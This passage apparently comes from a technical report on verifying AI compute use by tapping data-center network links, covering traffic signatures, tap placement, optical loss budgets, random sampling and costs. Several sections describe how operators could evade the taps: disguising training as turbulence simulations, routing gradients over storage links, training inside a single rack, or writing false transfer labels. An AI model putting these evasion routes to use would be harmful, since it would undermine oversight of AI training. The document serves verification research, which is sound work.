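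The software determines whether the reused part of the cache also travels between machines. In the usual arrangement, as Wu, Chen and colleagues describe in *DualPath* (2026), the prefill machine fetches the reused part from storage and later sends it with the new part to the decode machine. They built an alternative in which the decode machine can fetch the reused part and pass it to the prefill machine, which returns only the new part. The same amount of data crosses the compute fabric, but in both directions. A verifier who assumed that KV caches always flow from prefill to decode would misread this system.

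### Smaller caches and longer distances

The 70-kilobyte figure comes from a late-2024 model, and developers have since worked hard to reduce it. Many newer models are hybrids, in which only some layers keep a record that grows with the text and the others have a memory of limited size. *Prefill-as-a-Service* reports how fast a node of eight Nvidia H200 GPUs produced KV cache from prompts of 32,000 tokens. Two conventional models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B, produced about 60 and 33 Gb/s, while four hybrids produced between 2.6 and 8.3 Gb/s.

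DeepSeek has reduced the cache further. At a context of a million tokens, its V4-Pro model needs a tenth of the KV cache of V3.2, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. DeepSeek's own report, also titled *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the V4 series' cache at about 2 percent of what a common older design would need. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims that the newer model needs about a quarter of V4-Flash's cache in working memory and an eighth in long-term storage. If a tenfold reduction applied to everyday prompts, the 5.2 gigabytes per second would fall to about 0.5. It may not apply fully, because developers quote these figures for very long texts and a hybrid stores some fixed amount of data for each request. Moonshot's internal trillion-parameter hybrid stores 191 mebibytes (about 200 megabytes) for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and only 12 times that for one of 128,000.

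Smaller KV caches probably restore the gap between inference and training within one data center, but they also make it practical to send the caches much further. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes reading long prompts in one data center and writing the answers in another, with ordinary Ethernet in between. For a prefill cluster of 32 GPUs serving the trillion-parameter model, the paper calculates an average of 13 Gb/s from measured processing speeds, but does not measure the traffic on a working link. Cankaya's pod has eight times as many GPUs and sends its users 0.77 Gb/s. If an operator adopted the scheme, most of its external traffic would be KV cache, and a verifier could no longer treat a large flow out of the building as suspicious in itself.

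KV cache transfers still look quite different from gradient exchanges. They start when requests arrive, so they rise and fall with demand, and their sizes vary with the length of the prompt, whereas gradient exchanges are the same size at every step, day and night. This variation reduces users' privacy, because anyone who knows the model can estimate the length of a user's prompt from the size of the transfer, even without reading the payload.

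### What agents do to the storage fabric

AI agents, which work on a task over many turns and use tools such as a web browser, reuse far more text than chatbots do. At each turn, the model needs the KV cache of everything so far, plus a little new text from the last tool it used. Wu and colleagues, several of whom work at DeepSeek, collected traces of coding tasks from the company's reinforcement learning. In the set with the longest texts, tasks averaged 157 turns. The average turn had a context of about 32,700 tokens, of which 429 were new, so 98.7 percent of the cache already existed.

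At 70 kilobytes per token, each turn requires loading about 2.3 gigabytes of cache to process 429 tokens, though the system can store the cache at half that size. This much cache does not fit in the machines' memory, so the operator stores it on disks. Wu and colleagues found that the storage connections of prefill nodes became the bottleneck for the whole system and left GPUs idle. They were presenting a remedy for this bottleneck, so they had an incentive to choose workloads that showed it, but the amount of data loaded per turn makes it plausible for agents in general.

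Heavy traffic at taps on the storage fabric is more a sign of inference than of training. A training cluster reads training data from storage and writes checkpoints to it, but the data for a language model is small, only 2 megabytes per step in the GPT-2 example. A cluster that serves agents can read thousands of times more from storage than a training cluster does between checkpoints, and it also constantly writes new cache back.

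The alternative route in *DualPath* also mixes the two networks' traffic, because cache that arrives over the storage fabric continues over the compute fabric. To protect the expert exchange from delays, Wu and colleagues reserve about 99 percent of the bandwidth for it and put KV cache on a separate low-priority lane that can use idle capacity. A tap that reads headers could separate the traffic by lane, but the operator assigns the lanes, so they are no more reliable than any other label the operator writes.

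### Loading a model

A cluster has to load a model's weights before it can serve users. The 671-billion-parameter model's weights take up 1.342 terabytes at two bytes each, the same size as one gradient in that format. If 16 nodes each fetch their share over a 400 Gb/s storage link, they could finish in under two seconds, although the disks may well be slower than the links.

Over a few seconds, loading a model can produce as much traffic as training. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, loading easily exceeded the limit of 1 megabyte per second they were testing. But a serving cluster may load its model once and keep it for weeks, while a training run with ten-second steps exchanges a gradient 8,640 times a day. The weights also move only from the disks to the accelerators, whereas every participant in a gradient exchange both sends and receives.

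Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider this a small problem and suggest several ways around it. The verifier could judge the total over a longer period or allow occasional bursts. A stricter option is to send the weights first to a server that the verifier trusts, which checks that they belong to a permitted model before passing them on. The exception for bursts would need a limit on how often it applies, because a cluster that generates text for reinforcement learning also loads weights repeatedly as the model changes.

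### Images and video

Pictures take up far more bytes than words, so generating them can produce more network traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, on their four-GPU cluster, generating one picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels every two seconds. Traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, close to their limit, which was designed for text. Traffic from text summaries of about 500 words, requested at the same rate, stayed far below it.

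They also generated five-second videos with the open model Wan2.2. A video file is larger than an image but takes much more computation to produce, so the bursts were further apart and the traffic was lower than for images.

If 256 GPUs produced images at the same rate per GPU, they would send about 45 megabytes per second at the peaks, half of Cankaya's estimate for a chatbot on a pod of that size. Faster chips would raise the figure. But at the earlier rate of 17 gigabytes per second for each node, training on the same number of GPUs would send about 540 gigabytes of gradients per second, about 12,000 times as much. Finished images are therefore unlikely to make inference hard to tell from training. The experiment provides little evidence about video models too large for one node, which would have to exchange intermediate results between nodes while running.

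### Scientific computing

The same accelerators can run simulations of weather, fluids or molecules. An agreement that limits AI training would presumably allow these, so a verifier has to recognize them, and an operator might try to disguise training as one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test such simulations, but the basic communication patterns are well known and can be roughly compared with those of training by calculation.

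Many simulations divide space into a grid and give each accelerator one block. A cell's new value depends on the cells around it, so before each time step every accelerator sends the outer layer of its block to its neighbors. Engineers call this a halo exchange. Suppose a block has 512 cells on each side and each cell holds ten quantities of eight bytes. The block takes up 10.7 gigabytes, and its six faces total 126 megabytes. At 20 steps per second, the accelerator sends 2.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 2.1 gigabytes of gradients per second for each accelerator in the 128-accelerator training example.

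Simulation traffic resembles training traffic in pattern as well as volume. A halo exchange repeats with the same partners and message sizes for as long as the simulation runs, which may be weeks. A large simulation can also span thousands of accelerators in many racks, unlike a model that serves users. In a ring all-reduce, too, each accelerator sends only to a neighbor, and the amount it sends hardly changes as the cluster grows. A verifier looking at a single link could easily mistake one for the other, but can distinguish them by combining data from many links. The partners in a simulation form a grid, and information spreads only one block per step, while a gradient exchange has to carry every accelerator's contribution to all the others before the next step can begin.

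Other simulations, including many studies of turbulence, rely on Fourier transforms, which rewrite a field as a sum of waves. Each accelerator starts with a slab of the grid and transforms it in two directions. For the third direction it needs data from every other slab, so all the accelerators have to exchange pieces. A grid with 4,096 points on each side and 16 bytes per point takes 1.1 terabytes, or 8.6 gigabytes for each of 128 accelerators. Nearly all of that crosses the network in each exchange, which takes at least 0.17 seconds on a 400 Gb/s link, and a time step usually needs several exchanges.

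The expert exchange in a language model also links every accelerator in a group with every other, but it is easy to distinguish from the Fourier transform's exchange. While the model generates answers, the expert exchange sends about 7 kilobytes per token to each expert, and the amounts vary with the text. The Fourier transform always sends 67 megabytes between every pair of accelerators.

A third kind of scientific traffic uses little of the links' capacity. Programs that solve large systems of equations often improve a guess step by step, and at each step they add up a few numbers from all the accelerators. This is an all-reduce, the same operation that combines gradients in training, but on perhaps eight bytes. With 1,024 accelerators arranged in a tree, the sum takes ten rounds of messages to reach the top and the result takes ten to come back. If each message takes 2 microseconds, the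 accelerators wait 40 microseconds, however much bandwidth the links have. A detector that treated every all-reduce as a sign of training would raise a false alarm here, but checking the size of the messages would easily prevent it. An active tap would also slow these programs the most, since any delay it adds is repeated in every round.

Some scientific work produces even less network traffic. Weather services run the same forecast many times with slightly different starting conditions, and the runs don't need to exchange data until they finish. Little traffic passes between them, as in a cluster that serves separate copies of a chatbot.

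The Fourier transform is the hardest case to distinguish from training. Accelerators can combine gradients without a ring. Each one sends every other accelerator the piece of the gradient that the other will add up, then sends its own finished sum to all of them. Each accelerator sends as much data as it would in a ring, divided equally among the others in both steps. Two exchanges of a Fourier transform produce the same pattern. If an operator declared a training run as a turbulence simulation with a suitable grid size and adjusted the timing to match, the traffic metadata could agree perfectly with the declaration. To detect the training, the verifier would have to examine some of the payload, or rerun part of the simulation and compare the results.

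## Where a tap can sit and what it sees there

A tap records only the traffic on its own link, so its position determines what a verifier can learn from it. External traffic crosses every level of the network between an accelerator and the outside world. Internal traffic crosses only the levels needed to connect its endpoints. Two GPUs in the same node exchange data inside the node, and two nodes in the same pod use the pod's own switches. Cankaya states that taps on all the links at one level capture the traffic that crosses that level or goes higher, but miss everything that stays below it.

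### From the edge of the building to the chip

The outermost capture point is the data center's edge, where fibers leave the building. Cankaya estimates that a data center with 200,000 GPUs that only served chatbots would send out about 600 Gb/s, which two 400 Gb/s links could carry. He budgets for 100 times as much, or 150 links, because he has no data on what else crosses the edge. Taps at the edge miss the traffic between accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that such a tap directly prevents only the removal of results from hidden work, not the work itself. They would probably divide the job among many devices, perhaps one per pod, because a single central device would have to track too many connections.

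Inside the building, commands and user requests travel to the nodes over an ordinary Ethernet network, often called the management network. A tap on a node's link to this network can show which training scripts and scheduling commands that node received. Each node needs at least one such link, so a 256-GPU pod has at least 32. Many data centers also have a second, "out-of-band" network for restarting and repairing machines when the management network fails. Cankaya leaves it out of his diagram for simplicity, but a verifier would have to tap it too.

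Taps on the storage fabric record which datasets the nodes read, which models they load and when they save checkpoints. Cankaya's example pod has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s each. These taps can reveal that someone has loaded an undeclared model, but not that someone is using a declared model for extra, undeclared work.

The links between pods carry the gradients of any training run that spans several pods. If every GPU can send data out of its pod at full speed, a 256-GPU pod has 256 of these links at 400 Gb/s, and the whole data center has about 200,000.

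Within a pod, the nodes plug into leaf switches, and spine switches connect the leaf switches to each other. A pod without bottlenecks has another 256 links between the two layers. Taps on these links also capture the KV caches and intermediate results that move between nodes on different leaf switches. Cankaya expects this to be the lowest practical level for taps in most data centers. But taps here can miss gradient exchanges, which is a serious gap. In a common layout, the first GPU of every node plugs into one leaf switch, the second GPU of every node into another, and so on. GPUs with the same number can then combine their gradients through a single leaf switch, below the taps. Capturing that traffic would require taps on the cables between the nodes and the leaf switches, where passive taps may not work because the links have little light to spare.

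Some newer systems connect a whole rack with copper. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 GPUs with about 5,000 copper cables, by Lockwood's count. For the current version, Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia lists 216 terabytes per second of bandwidth between the GPUs and 32.4 terabytes per second for all the rack's network connections. Even if every link were full, taps outside the rack would capture only about 13 percent of the traffic.

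The innermost links join each chip to its memory through thousands of tiny wires inside the chip's package. On a Rubin GPU, these links carry up to 19.2 terabytes per second. A tap here could capture nearly everything the chip works on, including the programs it runs. Baker and colleagues judge that tapping individual chips would be "very difficult", whether at the memory or at links such as NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. It would require replacing or modifying some of the fastest hardware in existence. NVLink is also proprietary, and the memory is in the same package as the chip.

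Baker and colleagues expect taps between servers, or further out, to be easier because the data rates are closer to 100 gigabytes per second, the specifications are more open and the parts are easier to swap. Even at that rate, one tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it would have to record only samples. These taps also capture a smaller share of the communication. Baker and colleagues suggest the taps might supplement the re-running of declared work rather than provide an independent guarantee.

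| Capture point | What it shows | What it misses | Number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility edge | Requests, answers, commands, files entering or leaving | Everything that stays in the building | 2 to 150 for 200,000 GPUs |
| Management network | Which node received which job | Data on the other networks | At least 32 per pod |
| Storage fabric | Datasets, loaded models, checkpoints | Extra use of a loaded model | 128 per pod |
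| Between pods | Gradients of runs that span pods | Work inside one pod | 256 per pod |
| Between switch layers | KV caches and model parallelism between some nodes | Traffic through a single leaf switch or inside a node | 256 per pod |
| Inside a rack (NVL72) | Tensor parallelism and other traffic between GPUs | What each GPU does alone | About 5,000 copper cables |
| Chip to memory | Nearly everything the chip works on | Data that never leaves the chip | Thousands of wires per chip |

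The pod figures are for Cankaya's 256-GPU example. Operators who give each pod less outgoing capacity need fewer links, and therefore fewer taps.

### Covering every path

A verifier who wants to rule out a certain kind of traffic needs at least one tap on every path that could carry it. Suppose the verifier tapped all 256 links between a pod and its neighbors but did not tap the storage fabric. The pod's storage ports can together send 3.2 terabytes per second. If the pod first combined its own gradients for a 671-billion-parameter model, it would then send about 2.7 terabytes to exchange the result with many other pods. If the storage switches let pods reach each other, the storage links could carry that in under a second, and the taps would record no gradients.

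Covering every path is easier where the networks are physically separate. In Nvidia's pod designs, the compute fabric has its own switches. Google has recently moved towards separation too. Its earlier TPU pods exchanged data over the company's general data-center network, according to ServeTheHome (2026). The newest training chip, TPU 8t, has a dedicated network, Virgo, between pods. Google Cloud describes a second network, Jupiter, that connects the racks to storage and other services. A verifier could look for gradients on Virgo without picking them out from storage traffic, but would still have to tap Jupiter in case the operator sent gradients that way.

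Putting more than one tap on a path helps expose unexpected routes, because data that passes the first tap should also reach the second. Leaving some links untapped to save money is riskier, since an operator who knew which ones could send data over them. Cankaya would therefore tap every link between pods and record from randomly chosen links for short periods, so the operator can't predict which data the verifier will capture.

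Taps can't show that the list of links is complete. A hidden cable or a radio transmitter would bypass them, so Baker and colleagues add physical inspections, barriers, cameras and sensors. Taps at the edge give full coverage only if the building has no other connection to the outside.

### Racks and pods that can train alone

Taps that cover every path down to a given level still miss whatever fits below it. This mattered less when a node held eight GPUs and any large training run needed hundreds of nodes, but the units are now much larger.

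Google's pods are the extreme case. Vahdat reports in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips and reaches 121 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second). Cankaya warns that if the compute fabric were tapped only between pods, a complete training run for a leading model could take place inside a pod like this without its traffic crossing a tap.

Taps inside the pod would shrink the blind spot. In the older TPU v4 pods, copper connects the 64 chips in each rack and optical fiber connects the 64 racks (Jouppi and Swing, 2023). The chips in a rack form a 4×4×4 cube, with 16 links to other racks on each of its six faces. That makes 96 optical links per rack and 6,144 per pod, which matches Lockwood's number. If TPU 8t racks are wired the same way, a 9,600-chip pod has 150 racks and 14,400 such links. Taps on all of them would reduce the largest unobserved unit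 from 9,600 chips to 64, but Google's optical links are unusually hard to tap.

Nvidia's systems are smaller but growing. In 2025 the company planned a rack called NVL576 that would train at 5 exaflops using 8-bit numbers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. Cankaya worries that a single copper rack like this could pretrain one of today's leading models.

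At its March 2026 conference, Nvidia changed NVL576 to a system of several racks and announced a larger one, NVL1152. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that the links joining the GPUs in these systems will partly use optics built into the chip package. According to The Decoder, the new single rack, Kyber, holds 144 GPUs, and NVL1152 consists of eight of these racks. The first version will use Rubin Ultra GPUs, which Nvidia expects to sell from the second half of 2027, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026).

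This change is mostly in the naming. The 2025 rack's speed was 15 exaflops for 4-bit inference, and one Rubin Ultra GPU reaches 0.1 exaflops, so the rack must have held about 144 GPUs. Nvidia was evidently counting the four pieces of silicon in each GPU separately. The rack that worried Cankaya is therefore still coming as a 144-GPU rack, and the new NVL576 has four times as many GPUs. Lockwood is less sure, because the rack Nvidia showed in 2026 seemed to him to have half the GPU density of the 2025 design. In the larger systems, a verifier can at least tap the fiber between racks.

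### How much training one rack could do

The amount of training that could take place unobserved in one rack in a year is

peak speed × utilization × seconds in a year,

where utilization is the share of the peak speed that the rack achieves in practice. For a Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA lists a training speed of 1.26 × 10^18 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, that gives

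1.26 × 10^18 × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

A utilization of 40 percent is probably optimistic for 8-bit training. DeepSeek reported using about 2.66 million GPU-hours to pretrain its V3 model, which implies a utilization of roughly 17 percent of its chips' 8-bit peak. The table therefore also includes a utilization of 20 percent.

| System | Number format | Peak speed (exaflops) | One year at 20% | One year at 40% |
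|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 16-bit | 0.288 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 8-bit | 1.26 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 4-bit | 2.52 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Rubin Ultra rack, 2025 plan | 8-bit | 5 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576, 2026 plan | 8-bit | about 20 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| TPU 8t pod | 8-bit | about 60 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^26 |

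The last two speeds are estimates. The first is four times the speed of the 2025 rack. The second assumes that Google's figure of 121 exaflops is for 4-bit numbers, which the chip supports, and that the chip runs half as fast with 8-bit numbers.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26. One NVL72 could pass the European threshold in about eight months at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, or about fifteen months at 20 percent. It would need at least six years to reach the Californian threshold, which a TPU 8t pod could reach in 48 to 96 days.

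Among known models, DeepSeek-V3 is the most worrying example of what a single rack could train. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations in total. One NVL72 rack could do that in 11 to 22 weeks. The rack also has enough memory, since training the model takes roughly 5 to 13 terabytes and the rack's GPUs have 20.7.

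One current rack would take too long to train most larger models. Meta put the pretraining of its largest Llama 3 model at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would take an NVL72 more than two years even at 40 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is eight times what the 2025 version of the Rubin Ultra rack could do in a year. Cankaya's concern about a single rack therefore looks exaggerated, but a TPU 8t pod could match Grok 4's training in about eight months at 40 percent utilization, so his concern about Google's pods looks justified.

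These figures will get worse for the verifier as racks get faster. The 4-bit training speed of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack rose by a factor of 3.5 in one generation, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026). Fewer racks are therefore needed to reach a fixed threshold, and taps between racks would have to capture the traffic of ever smaller groups.

### What the outer taps can still catch

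Cankaya replies that a hidden run still needs instructions and data from outside, and still has to send its results out. If the taps at the edge could capture and check all of this traffic perfectly, no other taps would be needed.

The reply is fairly strong for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3, because so much data has to move. At four bytes per token, the training text takes up 59 terabytes, which would have to reach the rack over some tapped link. Saved checkpoints would cross the storage fabric. The finished weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which is a lot to move past a tap at the edge unnoticed.

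But Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could disguise training data as harmless input or generate it inside the cluster. The weights don't have to leave the rack either. The model could answer questions from there, and a useful answer may be only a few kilobytes long. Storage taps wouldn't show an undeclared model being loaded, because a new model starts from random numbers that the rack can generate itself.

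Baker and colleagues mention another check that could help if the taps could also send data into the cluster. The verifier could fill most of the cluster's memory with random numbers and ask for them back. A rack that returned them all would have had little room left for a hidden model. For an NVL72, the check would have to cover more than the GPUs, because the rack's other processors have up to 54 terabytes of memory and could hold the random numbers while the GPUs kept training. Any disks inside the rack would create the same problem. If the operator moved the hidden run to the storage fabric before the check, a tap there would record several terabytes leaving the rack.

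## How traffic is copied from optical and copper links

A tap on an optical fiber needs only a passive splitter, a piece of glass that diverts a small part of the light into a second fiber. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes two kinds: two strands of glass fused together so that light leaks from one core into the other, and a glass chip with etched light paths. Neither contains transistors or firmware, and glass is transparent, so both parties can inspect a splitter fairly easily.

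Light could travel backwards through a splitter, from the verifier's equipment into the operator's link. An optical isolator prevents this by letting light pass in only one direction. The operator can also put another splitter on the tap's output to see everything the tap sends to the verifier.

### How much light a link can spare

The drawback of a splitter is that it takes light from the live link. Engineers measure such losses in decibels (dB):

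loss in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power in ÷ power out).

A loss of 3 dB halves the signal's power, and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it. Losses in decibels add up along a link, and the link budget is the largest total loss at which the receiver still works.

A link's loss budget depends on the kind of fiber. Single-mode fiber has a core about 9 micrometers wide, which gives the light only one path. A common 400 Gb/s single-mode link, 400G-DR4, reaches 500 meters and has a budget of 3.0 dB, or 2.7 dB if its connectors reflect too much light. Multimode fiber has a core about 50 micrometers wide and works with cheaper lasers. Its light takes many paths of slightly different lengths, which blurs the pulses, so a 400 Gb/s link reaches only about 100 meters and has a budget of about 1.9 dB.

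Cankaya allows for a loss of 0.4 dB per kilometer in single-mode fiber and 3 dB per kilometer in multimode, which comes to only 0.02 dB and 0.15 dB over 50 meters. Connectors add much more loss, at about 0.35 dB each. Nvidia's reference design runs each cable through two patch panels, which makes four connections, while a direct cable has two.

A 90/10 splitter leaves 90 percent of the light on the live link, which costs 10 × log₁₀(1/0.9) = 0.46 dB. The copy gets a tenth of the light and is 10 dB weaker than the original. A 95/5 splitter costs the live link 0.22 dB, and its copy is 13 dB weaker. Imperfections in the glass and two welded joints add up to 0.3 dB in either case. For a single-mode link with four connections and a 90/10 splitter, the remaining margin is

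3.0 − 0.02 − (4 × 0.35) − 0.46 − 0.3 = 0.82 dB.

The table gives the margin for other 50-meter links.

| Link | Without a tap | With a 90/10 splitter | With a 95/5 splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode, two connections | 2.28 dB | 1.52 dB | 1.76 dB |
| Single-mode, four connections | 1.58 dB | 0.82 dB | 1.06 dB |
| Multimode, two connections | 1.05 dB | 0.29 dB | 0.53 dB |
| Multimode, four connections | 0.35 dB | −0.41 dB | −0.17 dB |

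Cankaya treats a margin under 0.5 dB as infeasible and considers at least 1.5 dB comfortable. By that standard, single-mode links can handle either splitter, while multimode links can handle only the 95/5 splitter, and only barely, with direct cabling. An even split would lose 3 dB, using up the whole single-mode budget.

These margins apply to links that meet their specifications, and some links in service are worse. Cankaya cites Meta's measurements of its own optical links, in which a small share received much less light than the rest. He expects a loss of even 0.5 dB to raise the failure rate measurably across a large fleet. Even a brief interruption to a link can disrupt a training job that needs all its GPUs at every step. He therefore prefers 95/5 splitters where they are feasible, though they make the copy harder to read.

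### Reading the weak copy

Engineers state the power of a light signal in dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt. A 400G-DR4 transmitter typically sends 0 to +3 dBm (one to two milliwatts) on each of its four 100 Gb/s lanes. The copy has −10 to −7 dBm per lane with a 90/10 splitter and −13 to −10 dBm with a 95/5 splitter.

The best ordinary photodiode receiver that Cankaya found for this lane speed needs −9.7 dBm, even with extra signal processing. Avalanche photodiodes, which multiply the current that the light produces, are more sensitive, and a module already on sale needs −12.1 dBm. The newest links use lanes of about 200 Gb/s, and the best published result for an ordinary photodiode at that speed is much worse, at −4.8 dBm. Each symbol is shorter on a faster lane, so the receiver has less light with which to detect it.

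| Receiver | Lane speed | Margin after a 90/10 splitter | Margin after a 95/5 splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photodiode | 100 Gb/s | −0.3 to +2.7 dB | −3.3 to −0.3 dB |
| Avalanche photodiode | 100 Gb/s | +2.1 to +5.1 dB | −0.9 to +2.1 dB |
| Ordinary photodiode | 200 Gb/s | −5.2 to −2.2 dB | −8.2 to −5.2 dB |

A tap can therefore read today's single-mode links, but a splitter that takes less light from the live link probably requires an avalanche photodiode. For the faster lanes, Cankaya thinks the tap will almost certainly have to amplify the copy before reading it, which could add hundreds or thousands of dollars for each link read at one time. Amplifiers also add noise, and he says it is an open question whether the copy would still be clean enough.

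A live multimode fiber link can spare at most 5 percent of its light, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength its lasers use. A dedicated receiver for that wavelength might need about −6 dBm, but 5 percent of a +3 dBm signal is only −10 dBm.

An operator with multimode links could replace them with single-mode ones. If data passes through several layers of switches, only the links at one layer need replacing. Cankaya estimates that this would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a data center if the buyer specified it from the start, and 1 percent as a full retrofit. A more speculative option is a small device between the server and its plug-in optical module that copies the electrical signal before it becomes light. Multimode links may also become less common anyway, because manufacturers are moving to single-mode fiber as links get faster.

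### Google's fibers and optics inside the chip package

The optical links in Google's newer TPU pods carry light in both directions on the same fiber at the same wavelength. A tap would need circulators, which separate the light traveling in each direction but lose a lot of it. The links also pass through optical circuit switches, which steer light between fibers without converting it to electricity and already account for much of the light loss the links can tolerate.

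Google could install ordinary transceivers (the modules that convert between electrical signals and light) with a separate fiber for each direction, but the pod would then need twice as many switch ports as it does with two-way fibers. Cankaya suggests that faster transceivers might offset this increase by carrying the same data over fewer links.

Two-way links may also spread beyond Google. In November the Optical Internetworking Forum, an industry group that writes specifications, started a project on two-way optics at 200 Gb/s, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OIF Launches 7 New Projects Targeting 448G Electrical Interfaces* (2026). Designs that use a different wavelength in each direction would be easier to tap, because a filter can separate the two signals.

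Co-packaged optics are a milder problem. They put the parts that produce and detect light inside the switch chip or GPU package instead of in a plug-in module. A fiber still leaves the package, so it can be fitted with a splitter. But an operator can't replace the sealed parts with ones that have more light to spare, as they could with a plug-in module. These optics will also use the faster lanes, whose copies are the hardest to read. SemiAnalysis expects cost, reliability and the bargaining power of equipment makers to decide how widely operators use them between racks.

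### Tapping copper

Fast signals fade quickly in copper. At 224 Gb/s per lane, a signal can lose up to 45 dB, which leaves about 1/30,000 of its original power. The receiver needs heavy digital processing to recover the bits, and a tap would need it too. Cankaya considers two places where a tap could get the data after that processing.

One place to copy traffic is inside the switch chip that connects the GPUs in a rack, such as Nvidia's NVSwitch. The chip already turns the signals into bits, so a modified version could copy a sample of those bits to a monitoring port. This would take very little space on the chip and add no delay to the live traffic. But the design is proprietary, so nobody could build such a chip without the manufacturer's cooperation.

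Many ordinary network switches can copy traffic to a monitoring port. According to Omdia's *Deep Packet Inspection in the Cloud Era* (2024), a busy switch drops the copied packets first, which makes the feature suitable only for spot checks at low speeds. The operator also controls the switch's settings. A chip made for verification would have to fix both problems.

The other place to copy traffic is a retimer, a chip in the cable's path that recovers the bits from a weakened signal and retransmits them. Retimers for 224 Gb/s lanes were due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. Standard retimers have no output for the recovered bits, so the manufacturer would have to add one. Current retimers also delay the signal by about 60 nanoseconds, and the faster ones probably delay it more. The delay is small compared with a gradient exchange that takes half a second, but it recurs in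 every tensor-parallel exchange in every layer.

Cankaya expects either method to be costly and complex, and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin. The volume of data is another difficulty. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* lists up to 260 terabytes per second of bandwidth for the links among the 72 GPUs in its Helios rack. The Optical Internetworking Forum has started work on electrical links at 448 Gb/s per lane, twice the present speed. Without copper taps, work that stays inside one of these racks remains unobserved.

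### Sampling links at random

Even where splitters work well, recording everything is out of the question. Cankaya's 256-GPU pod has 256 links to other pods, each able to carry 400 Gb/s in both directions:

256 × 400 Gb/s × 2 = 204.8 terabits per second, or 25.6 terabytes per second.

At full load, that would be 2.2 exabytes (2.2 million terabytes) a day for one pod. Training doesn't fill the links all the time. The average load was about 4 percent in the earlier example with 128 accelerators, but even at that load, each pod would produce some 90,000 terabytes a day.

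Cankaya would install a splitter on every link and send the copies to an optical switch. The switch picks one link at random and passes its light to a programmable chip that timestamps and records the data, while the copies from the other 255 links go unrecorded. The selection happens after the splitters, so it doesn't change the live traffic.

A small sample is useful because each piece of data is distinctive. A gradient reflects all the text in a batch, and no other computation is likely to produce the same long list of numbers. The operator would attach a short label to every transfer, giving the job, the kind of data, the model layer and the training step. A verifier could then rerun that part of the declared job and compare the result with the sample. Without labels, the verifier would have to search for a match among a huge number of intermediate results. If the operator wrote a false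 label, the comparison should fail.

Suppose that 1 percent of a pod's transfers belong to undeclared work and that the comparison always recognizes them. The chance that 300 random samples all miss them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent.

At one sample per minute, that takes five hours. The sampler would have to stay on each link for a while, because the link is usually idle. In the 128-accelerator example, gradients cross the link for about 0.4 seconds in every ten, so the sampler would need to wait up to ten seconds for a burst.

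For his cost estimate, Cankaya assumes that the tap samples 0.01 percent of the links' capacity, or about 20 Gb/s, which is equivalent to recording one direction of one link 5 percent of the time. Sampling at this rate would still produce about 220 terabytes a day for each pod, and the tap might have to store the data itself, because no operator keeps copies of its compute traffic. But a verifier could record much less, since 300 samples of 100 megabytes each take up only 30 gigabytes.

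A 400G-DR4 link spreads its data over four fibers in each direction, which complicates the use of an optical switch. Covering 256 such links in both directions takes 2,048 splitters, but Cankaya counts about 256 in the cost estimate. A switch that picks one fiber also receives only a quarter of the link's data in one direction. Cankaya lists this as an unsolved problem. Transceivers that put all four lanes on one fiber at different wavelengths would avoid it, and he would prefer them in a retrofit.

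### Cost and supply

Cankaya estimates costs from retail prices and data sheets. His figures cover only materials, not the guards, cameras and inspections that would keep an operator from running cables around the taps. He compares them with the cost of xAI's Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates at about $9.3 billion for 200,000 GPUs, or $12 million per pod.

Taps at the edge of the facility are by far the cheapest. Assuming 100 times the traffic of a chatbot service, they need about 300 transceivers at $450 each and 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each. That comes to $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the cost of the data center. Even with ten times that traffic, the share would be only 0.1 percent.

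Tapping the optical links between pods costs about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2 percent, for the switch, the programmable chip and the other parts. Tapping deeper in the compute fabric costs more, up to 1.5 percent, mostly because the operator may have to replace multimode transceivers there.

For the storage fabric, Cankaya's summary gives 0.3 to 0.5 percent, but his appendix gives 0.6 to 0.75 percent. The parts listed in the appendix explain most of the difference. Chips cost $15,000 to $30,000 per pod and optical receivers cost $20,000 to $30,000, for a total of $35,000 to $60,000, which matches the summary. Replacing multimode transceivers adds almost $40,000 and brings the total close to the higher range. That range probably includes the replacement, although the appendix says it doesn't.

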